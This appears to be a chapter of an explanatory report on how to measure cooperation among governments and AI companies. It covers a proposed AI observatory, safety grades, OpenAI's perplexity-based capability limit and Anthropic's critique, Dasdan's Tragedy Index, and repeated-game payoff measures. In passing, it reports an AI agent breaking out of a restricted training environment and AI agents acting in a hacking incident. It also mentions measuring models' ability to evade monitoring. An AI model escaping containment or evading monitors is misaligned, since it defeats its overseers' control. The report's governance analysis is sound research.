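One proposal would begin with shared information instead of limits. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, want an international body that collects evidence about AI and leaves decisions to governments. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988, though the observatory would have to work much faster. It would have six tasks:

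- keep a standard database of AI incidents
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
- gather basic facts about spending, locations and uses
- study the effects on areas such as jobs, education and health care
- offer governments model laws that they can adapt
- publish a yearly report, with forecasts for the next two or three years

Mulgan and colleagues argue that governments can't sensibly regulate what they don't understand, and that "no country will benefit from out-of-control AI". If that is true, shared facts could change decisions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether states race or pause depends on how severe they think a catastrophe would be. An observatory that persuaded both governments that the danger was grave could therefore make a pause possible. Evidence that the danger was small would have the opposite effect, and two governments in a prisoner's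 dilemma could agree on every fact and still race.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle for AI than it was for climate science. The IPCC can draw on published research, while companies and governments keep much of the most important information about AI to themselves. Mulgan and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers, and involving governments, universities and scientific bodies to give the observatory legitimacy. A registry would also have to be careful about what it disclosed, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing rivals' capabilities can make developers take more risks. The UN now has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which could do part of the work of the yearly report.

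The incident database would be the most useful part for measuring cooperation. A government that reports a serious failure in one of its own laboratories accepts embarrassment, and perhaps some loss of advantage, so that others can avoid the same mistake. Researchers could track how many reports each country files, how quickly it files them, and how many of its incidents become known only because someone else discovered them.

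## Scoring AI companies, and the search for a limit they could share

Companies run most of the laboratories where a serious AI incident would begin, so several groups grade companies on safety, much as others grade governments. Each grade describes a single company, and cooperation between companies is harder to measure. But in November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that rival laboratories could all use as a limit.

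### Grading one company at a time

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collects public documents and invites each company to disclose more in a survey. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then give letter grades and briefly explain them. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode.

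| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− |
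| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

The index's numerical scores are more informative than its letter grades. On the American scale it uses, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− is worth 2.7. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the boundary, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05.

The published figures fit an equal weighting of the six domains. If the domains do count equally, existential safety makes up a sixth of the total, and Anthropic could have scored zero in it and kept its C+. The Beijing index of governments has the same weakness.

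eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. They combine risk assessment with governance, transparency and other practices, so a company can improve its grade by publishing better documents.

### Whether raters agree

The grades are averages of expert judgements, so it matters how much the experts agree. The AI Pluralism Index, the measure of outside participation set out in *Measuring What Matters*, includes a check on agreement between raters. Simply counting matching answers overstates agreement, because two raters will sometimes match by luck.

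Suppose two raters each decide whether a company follows 100 practices. Each answers yes 80 times, and they give the same answer on 80 of the 100. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have matched 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which the discussion of alliances mentioned, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

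The raters agreed 80% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was a mediocre 0.375. The raters may need clearer instructions, or the practices may be hard to judge.

Strong agreement among reviewers would show that other raters would probably give similar grades, but the grades could still be wrong. The seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index work from the same body of evidence, so they could all miss the same thing. One of them, Yi Zeng, also leads the institutions behind the Beijing index, which borrows some of the Safety Index's grades. Any agreement between the two indices is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

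The Pluralism Index also accounts for missing evidence by reporting two scores, one that treats unknown practices as absent and one that leaves them out. A company that follows four of ten practices, doesn't follow two, and discloses nothing about the other four would score 40% by the first method and 67% by the second. The difference shows how much the company's score depends on practices it hasn't disclosed.

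Disclosure also had a large effect on the scores in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues rated 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. The study counted only what companies had made public, so a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it didn't want to describe its defences to thieves.

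### What cooperation between companies would look like

None of these scores measures cooperation between companies. All nine companies could earn an A by working carefully on their own and never speaking to each other, while two companies with a D could agree to inspect each other's laboratories. Better evidence would be:

- shared incident reports, in which a company tells its rivals about a failure in time for them to avoid it
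- joint testing, in which companies let each other examine their models, ideally before release
- mutual commitments, in which each company accepts a limit because the others accept it too

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced some evidence of this kind by investigating how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Other developers can learn a good deal from an outside investigation. But treating this one as a sign of cooperation would require a record of what OpenAI volunteered and how soon, because a company may have little choice but to share information once another company has noticed the break-in.

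In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Direct competitors rarely do this. But the models were already on sale, so each company gave up less than it would have by letting the other test an unreleased one.

Common testing methods are a smaller step. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without a model's help. If every company ran the test the same way, outsiders could compare the results without any company having to show its model to a rival.

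Six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) points out that it creates no legally binding rules. The promises mainly concern how each company will manage itself. A tally of joint commitments would count the accord, even though a company could keep those promises without adjusting its pace to anyone else's.

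### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks in general. Their objection is strong, because a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system seems to be eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

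Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may become less safe. OpenAI now argues for shared rules on similar grounds, so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind.

The payoffs from the earlier assurance game help show what each side gets right. A player got 4 if both held back, 2 if both pushed ahead, and 0 if it held back alone.

| Promise | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival pushes ahead |
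|---|---|---|
| "We will hold back." | 4 | 0 |
| "We will hold back if you do." | 4 | 2 |

The conditional promise requires much less trust, because it protects the company that makes it if that company can see what its rival does and respond in time. But if both companies make the conditional promise and both push ahead, neither has broken it, and both would get a perfect compliance grade while the race continued. The critics are right that replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one removes a restraint, although Anthropic is also right that its own restraint could not end a race. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even the conditional promise would be weak, because each company would gain by breaking it once the other had stopped.

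Later in 2026, however, two companies paused or delayed training. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment, and that no specific security incident had prompted the delay.

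Both companies held back, at least for a while, after weakening their promises to do so. A score based on promises would have fallen when the pledges changed and missed the delays. Scoring actions instead would count the delays, but would require estimating how much each company would have slowed down anyway. If Anthropic needed six weeks to secure its systems in any case, its delay wasn't much of a sacrifice.

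Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere about slowing down, but argues that extra time would also help them strategically, because their models have advanced faster than other parts of the industry have adjusted. If a slower pace suits every leading company, their restraint is closer to harmony than to cooperation. The public would still benefit, but the restraint might end as soon as the companies' interests changed.

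### Finding a unit for the limit

The idea of an agreed limit is older than these delays. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, with an international agency to inspect them. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter on pacing AI development. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, and Constantin counts 1,134. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

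Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until shared safety standards existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But it is hard to check whether a company has slowed down without an agreed way to measure its pace, because it could release fewer products while its research sped up.

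On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

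Suppose three successive words are one token each, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains that a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

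Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss. It is about 1.39 in the example and 0 for a perfect predictor. The proposal uses the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity would apply to general intelligence even if AI systems did most of the development work. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had a log-perplexity of about 0.904. With natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%.

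He proposes that developers commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a replacement for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The limit would be "based on perplexity and other measurements".

Altman and Brockman made the idea company policy eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

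A convention could be enough to set a common scale, but a company may still be tempted to cross a shared limit while the others wait. The OpenAI proposal offers a scale but no way yet to enforce a limit.

### How fast the number is moving

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

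If successive limits were 0.1 apart, developers would have taken about four and a half years to get from one to the next at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new rate. Safety researchers would have that long to reach each milestone before the limit began to hold any developer back.

The recent trend covers less than a year, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. He also points to the flat part of the graph, where pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit based on loss alone would have reflected almost none of that progress.

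### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its own loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures. He describes the disclosure as responding in kind. The curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three models that Anthropic had not released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a Chinese news report (机器之心, 2026). The latest of these models, from November, scored well above the company's best public model on an internal index of capability.

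This exchange is some of the better evidence of cooperation between AI companies. OpenAI gave others useful information even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, publishing the figures helps competitors see where the company stands. Its closest rival did the same 12 days later. But a company gives up far less by sharing a measurement than by stopping at a limit. In some of the race models discussed earlier, knowing more about rivals' capabilities also leads developers to take greater risks.

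Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he sees three drawbacks. The most obvious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

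| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller mismatch, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

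The second drawback is that a company can change its loss through how it trains a model or formats the test. The way a model divides text into tokens has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the model gave three words a combined probability of 1/64. If another model gives those words the same combined probability but divides them into six tokens, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. It predicts the text equally well, but its perplexity is half as high. Davidmanheim argues that this matters in practice because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore look much closer to a common limit.

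Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI tested its models on code from a private collection that its rivals can't use. For now, as oaoage reports, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels.

A limit also gives a company a reason to cheat by making its model look weak, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it wants the model to look strong. It could, for instance, present the test in a format the model had rarely seen. As Goodhart's law predicts, loss could become a worse guide to capability once companies were held accountable for it.

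Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. A company could then keep to the limit and still end the pause with a much more capable system.

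These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan also wants to use several measures together, which according to oaoage would cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies are therefore closer than their exchange might suggest. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity, but neither has yet proposed a formula or a first limit that the other could accept.

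Loss has one clear advantage over computing power, the measure that many earlier proposals used. If a company learns to train a better model with the same chips, the model's loss will often be lower, even though the amount of computing power hasn't changed. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, in many cases far fewer. A limit on computing power set at that level would have missed most of them.

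### Other ways to set a limit

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting a combined capability index instead. Such a limit would cover reinforcement learning, and keeping some of the tests private would make it harder for companies to train their models on the questions. But if a new model gets nearly everything right, the index needs harder tests, and developers have to agree how the new scores relate to the old ones.

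Another of its proposals would limit the use of AI to develop AI. Companies could use a model for this research only some months after it had finished training, perhaps nine. That delay would be roughly 20 times as long as Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period. The rule doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is, and an auditor can check a date more easily than a capability. The weak point is deciding when a model has finished training, since a company could keep making small changes to an old model and call it the same one.

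Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the window he is worried about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Any first limit will therefore be partly a guess. It could still be useful, because developers who agree to stop at a somewhat arbitrary point at least have a reason to meet and examine the evidence before going on.

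### What outsiders can observe

Antitrust law gives companies a reason to avoid the clearest form of cooperation, a signed agreement. American law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products could be one. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A court might be more sympathetic to a narrow agreement on AI safety, but a cautious lawyer would not assume so.

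Companies can reduce the legal risk by announcing their limits separately. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's idea, laboratories use the measure "individually" even though they share the limits. But separate announcements make cooperation harder to identify. If two companies slow down in the same month, they may be responding to each other, to the same cyberattack, or to a shortage of chips.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's unreleased models date from August, September and November 2026, but the public saw their loss figures only in December. If a limit had been in force, a company could have crossed it in August and outsiders might not have known for almost four months. A company that suspected its rival of doing this would have less reason to stop.

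Outside evaluators can see more. METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October, and Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who suspects that the unredacted report contains the company's perplexity figures. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposes legislation that would give evaluators access similar to an employee's and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

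Legislation could ease both problems. Companies that obey a limit set by law aren't making a private deal with their competitors, so the antitrust risk would be much smaller. Evaluators inside each laboratory could run the same hidden test on every new model and publish only whether it was within the limit. Each company would then learn whether its rivals were complying, without learning exactly how far ahead or behind they were.

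## Grading how hard a problem is to coordinate on

Whether companies would keep to a shared limit on AI depends on the problem they face as well as on the companies. Even careful firms may break a limit if cheating is very profitable and nobody can see it. A few researchers have therefore graded problems instead of actors. The most direct attempt is the Tragedy Index, which Dasdan introduced in a working paper in December 2025 and revised in November 2026. AI gets the highest score of the ten problems he grades.

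### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan calls a coordination failure a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

- several actors decide independently
- each chooses between restraint and pushing ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others
- pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do, which game theorists call dominance
- everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pushed ahead
- enforcement is difficult, for example because no authority stands above the actors or because nobody can check what they do

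The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. The fifth explains why the players can't simply sign a contract. The first version of the paper presented all five as necessary and sufficient for a lasting tragedy. The revision claims less. It proves that the third and fourth conditions make a race the only stable outcome of a single round, but it only hypothesizes that the race will persist.

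To compute the index, Dasdan grades how strongly each condition holds as Low, Medium, High or Extreme, and codes these grades as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. He then takes the geometric average of the five codes by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. Since every code is a power of ten, this is the same as averaging the exponents, which run from 1 to 4, and raising 10 to that average. AI's exponents are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.6, so its index is 10 to the power 3.6, or about 3,981.

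| Problem | Actors | Harm to others | Dominance | Shared loss | Enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3,981 |
| Climate change | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear security | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 398 |
| Space debris | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 158 |
| Hockey helmets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

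The last row is an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A hockey player sees a little better without a helmet, but all the players would be safer if everyone wore one.

The AI grades are for future systems that match or exceed human intelligence. Dasdan also grades a milder case, in which developers compete fiercely but could recover from the losses. The grades for this case, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, give about 1,585. The first version of the paper gave about 1,000 for the same grades, an error that the revision corrects.

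### How much depends on the grades

Raising or lowering any one grade by one step multiplies or divides the index by about 1.58. If AI's enforcement grade were High instead of Extreme, its index would fall to about 2,512. Three one-step reductions would bring AI level with climate change.

Reasonable people could make all three. Dasdan rates enforcement as Extreme partly because developers can copy software and hide training runs. But his revision also accepts that large training runs need specialised chips and data centres, which outsiders can partly observe, and this is an argument for rating enforcement High.

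The grade for actors is more doubtful. AI gets a High because Dasdan counts everyone who develops or deploys AI, as well as states. On his scale, a group of three to five firms would be Low, and nuclear security gets a Low because few states are involved. If we count only the few laboratories at the frontier, AI drops two steps to Low. Combined with a High for enforcement, that gives a score of exactly 1,000.

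If every grade could be wrong by one step in either direction, AI's score could be anywhere from 398 to 10,000, and climate change's from 100 to about 6,310. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the scores alone which problem is harder.

The first version of the paper described AI as "orders-of-magnitude" harder to coordinate on than the historical cases. Taken at face value, AI's score of 3,981 is only about four times climate change's 1,000, and the size of that gap depends on the numbers assigned to the four grades. If the grades stood for 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI would score about 12 and climate change 8. Dasdan calls the choice of base somewhat arbitrary and says the index is useful for comparison, not for precise figures. The ranking is more robust than the gaps between scores, since AI also comes first with an ordinary average of the same codes, at 6,400 against 4,402 for nuclear security.

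Dasdan assigned all the ratings himself. Software has checked the proofs and arithmetic in his revised paper, but it can't check whether AI deserves a rating of Extreme. Having several experts grade the problems separately would at least show how much the scores depend on the grader, though knowing how the historical cases turned out could still influence their grades.

The index also doesn't show how hard a problem's conditions are to change, which is mainly what a government wants to know. Bank runs and climate change have the same score, but deposit insurance stopped most runs by ordinary depositors, while climate change has no comparable remedy. Dasdan can fairly reply that insurance removed one of the five conditions, and that the score describes the problem before the remedy.

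Bank runs raise a further difficulty because they resemble an assurance game. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, so withdrawing isn't a dominant strategy. In the first version of the paper, any absent condition reduces the whole index to zero, a score Dasdan labels "solved". A strict grader who agreed with Katzke and Futerman that the AI race is an assurance game would therefore cut its score from 3,981 to 0, although such a race could still end in disaster. The revision leaves open which game describes AI.

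Dasdan names evidence that would count against his account of AI, such as a voluntary, externally verifiable pause in capabilities work that includes the major developers and lasts at least 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay falls far short of that.

### The price of anarchy

The grade for shared loss rises with how much everyone loses if they fail to cooperate. This makes sense if the index is meant to show urgency, but a larger loss also gives each side a stronger reason to keep an agreement. Dasdan argues that a large loss doesn't by itself make coordination easier. He is right about a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each side still does better by cheating. When the players meet repeatedly, the size of the loss affects how hard it is to coordinate, and measures based on payoffs can show how.

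The best known of these measures is the price of anarchy. It is the players' total payoff in the best possible outcome divided by their total in the worst stable one. Suppose two states each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The best total is 6, and the total in the only stable outcome, where both push ahead, is 4, so the price of anarchy is 1.5.

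The ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. Subtracting 1 from every payoff changes nobody's decision, but the totals become 4 and 2, and the price of anarchy rises to 2. A price of anarchy for AI would therefore need a meaningful zero, and it isn't obvious what that would be. It could be the world without advanced AI, the world today, or human extinction. The ratio also depends on how it is defined, and in Dasdan's example two natural definitions give 3 and 5.

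A companion measure, the price of stability, uses the best stable outcome instead of the worst. In the assurance game from the discussion of trust, each state got 4 if both held back and 2 if both pushed ahead, and both outcomes were stable. The game's price of anarchy is 2, but its price of stability is 1, because the states will keep to the best outcome without enforcement once they expect it. In a prisoner's dilemma the two measures are equal. Reporting both would help distinguish problems that need reassurance from those that need penalties, a distinction the Tragedy Index doesn't make.

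### Temptation, patience and detection

The temptation ratio compares what a player gains by cheating with what mutual restraint is worth. With *T* for the payoff from exploiting the other side, *R* for mutual restraint and *P* for a race, it is

*t* = (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *P*)

In the example, *t* is (5 − 3) / (3 − 2) = 2, so the gain from cheating for one period is twice the gain from a period of cooperation. Adding a constant to every payoff, or doubling them all, does not change the ratio.

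Dasdan uses the ratio to work out when cooperation can last. Suppose that both states hold back until one catches the other cheating, and that they then race forever. A state that cheats for one period gains *T* − *R*. With probability *d* the other side notices, and the cheater loses *R* − *P* in every later period. With the discount factor δ weighting future benefits, as in the trade example of Downs and colleagues, all the later periods together are worth δ / (1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if

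*T* − *R* ≤ *d* × (*R* − *P*) × δ / (1 − δ)

which is the same as

δ ≥ *t* / (*t* + *d*)

With *t* = 2 and a 50% chance of detection, the discount factor must be at least 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If detection is certain, it must be at least 2 / 3, or about 0.67. If inspectors catch only one cheater in ten, it must be at least about 0.95.

The discount factor reflects patience, but it can also stand for the probability that the interaction continues, as *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's and sees a 20% chance each year that somebody wins the AI race outright, which would end the interaction. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. It would keep an agreement if violations were certain to be detected, but would cheat if inspectors caught only half of them.

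More frequent inspections would help. Over half a year, the same government's discount factor is about 0.87. If each half-yearly inspection had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and half a year of cheating brought half as much as a full year, the agreement would hold. But if one secret training run could give the cheater a decisive lead, the other side might never get a chance to retaliate, and the formula would make cooperation look easier to sustain than it is.

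The formula also leaves out false alarms, which Dasdan defers to later work. A small extension that includes them shows that they make cooperation much harder to sustain. If inspectors catch half of real violations but also accuse an innocent state in one period out of ten, the discount factor has to be about 0.91 instead of 0.8, because restraint is worth less when a false accusation may end cooperation anyway. With false alarms in one period out of five, no amount of patience can sustain this arrangement.

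The number of actors may matter less than the Tragedy Index suggests. Dasdan also models firms that have all become 50% more productive and can either shorten working hours or sell more. If the costs that depend on hours equal a fifth of revenue, the temptation ratio is 2 with two firms and about 5.4 with ten, and it never exceeds 6.5 with any number of firms. If defection is always detected, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.67 for two firms, 0.84 for ten and 0.87 for thousands. In this model, cooperation becomes much harder as the number of firms rises from two to ten, but only slightly harder after that. In practice, inspectors would also have more firms to watch, which could lower the chance of detection.

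The table changes one thing at a time in the two-state example, starting with a 50% chance of detection. The last column shows which way the Tragedy Index would probably move if the change were large enough to alter a grade.

| Change | Price of anarchy | Temptation ratio | Discount factor needed | Tragedy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | – |
| a race is worth 1 instead of 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | higher |
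| exploiting the other side is worth 5.5 instead of 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | higher |
| being exploited is worth −4 instead of 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | higher |
| detection is certain | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | lower |

When a race becomes more harmful, the price of anarchy and the Tragedy Index both rise, but players need less patience to sustain cooperation. A higher score on either measure therefore doesn't mean that cooperation is harder.

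### The fear of being exploited

The temptation ratio doesn't depend on the payoff from being exploited, although a state that expects betrayal will care about that payoff most. The condition on the discount factor shows only that cooperation can last once both sides expect it, not that they will start cooperating.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reviews research on predicting how often people cooperate in the early rounds of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The predictor combines the temptation to defect, the players' patience, and the loss from being exploited. It works like Kydd's trust threshold, but for a repeated game.

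In the example with certain detection and a discount factor of 0.8, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If the payoff from being exploited is −4 instead of 0, this threshold rises to 75%. At the minimum discount factor of 0.67, the threshold is 100% for both payoffs, so an agreement that only just satisfies the formula would fail if either state had any doubt about the other's cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the thresholds fall to about 22% for a payoff of 0 and 46% for −4. A government could therefore make an agreement safer by reducing the harm it would suffer if cheated, for instance by keeping a paused project ready to restart.

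### Changing the payoffs

Payoff measures can also suggest what to change. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule. Part of the extra speed arises because laboratories discount the future and ignore some of the danger they create for each other, and the rest comes from their contest for a prize. In the model, removing the contest before the other causes eliminates more than 90% of the difference in the risk of catastrophe between racing and coordination.

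That figure is more a result of the model's assumptions than a measurement. The strength of the contest is set so that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, and a different setting could give a different share. The common rule is also chosen to suit the laboratories best. It leaves out what customers gain and what outsiders lose, so a society that followed it might still move too fast or too slowly. Still, the result suggests that shrinking the prize could do more than appealing to the shared danger.

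Players can reduce the gain from exploiting each other by sharing their rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines the "self-interest level" as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the two-state example, if each state keeps a share *s* of its payoff and gives the rest to the other, a state gets 5*s* by exploiting the other and 3 by cooperating. So *s* can be at most 0.6, and each state would have to give away at least 40% of its payoff. The lowest possible level is 1 divided by the number of players, so a dilemma among many players may require them to give away almost all their rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to dilemmas that unfold over many steps.

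Companies could come close to this arrangement by owning shares in each other or by promising to give away exceptional profits. Governments would find it much harder, since they can't transfer 40% of a military advantage.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) takes a simpler approach and doesn't calculate a score. It models companies that each decide whether to develop AI responsibly. Each company weighs the same five terms as a state in Kydd's model of trust: the payoffs *R*, *T* and *P*, the payoff *S* from being exploited, and the probability *p* that the other side cooperates. Each term gives one factor, and the last column of the table lists data that could measure it.

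| Factor | What it means | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | a higher *p* | each company's estimate that a named rival will keep a specific promise, and the rival's record |
| Shared upside | a higher *R* | expected profits and accident risk if all the leading companies slow down |
| Low exposure | a higher *S* | sales, staff and investment that a company loses when it slows down alone |
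| Low advantage | a lower *T* | how long a technical lead lasts, and how much a company earns from it |
| Shared downside | a lower *P* | the chance and cost of a disaster in a race, as each company sees them |

Dasdan disagrees with Askell and colleagues about the last factor. Their list treats a worse outcome from racing as a reason to expect cooperation, but on his index it raises the score. The formula for the discount factor supports Askell and colleagues, provided the companies themselves would suffer from the disaster and believe it could happen. If the victims are mostly outsiders, *P* hardly changes for the companies, so even an enormous danger to the public may give them no more reason to cooperate.

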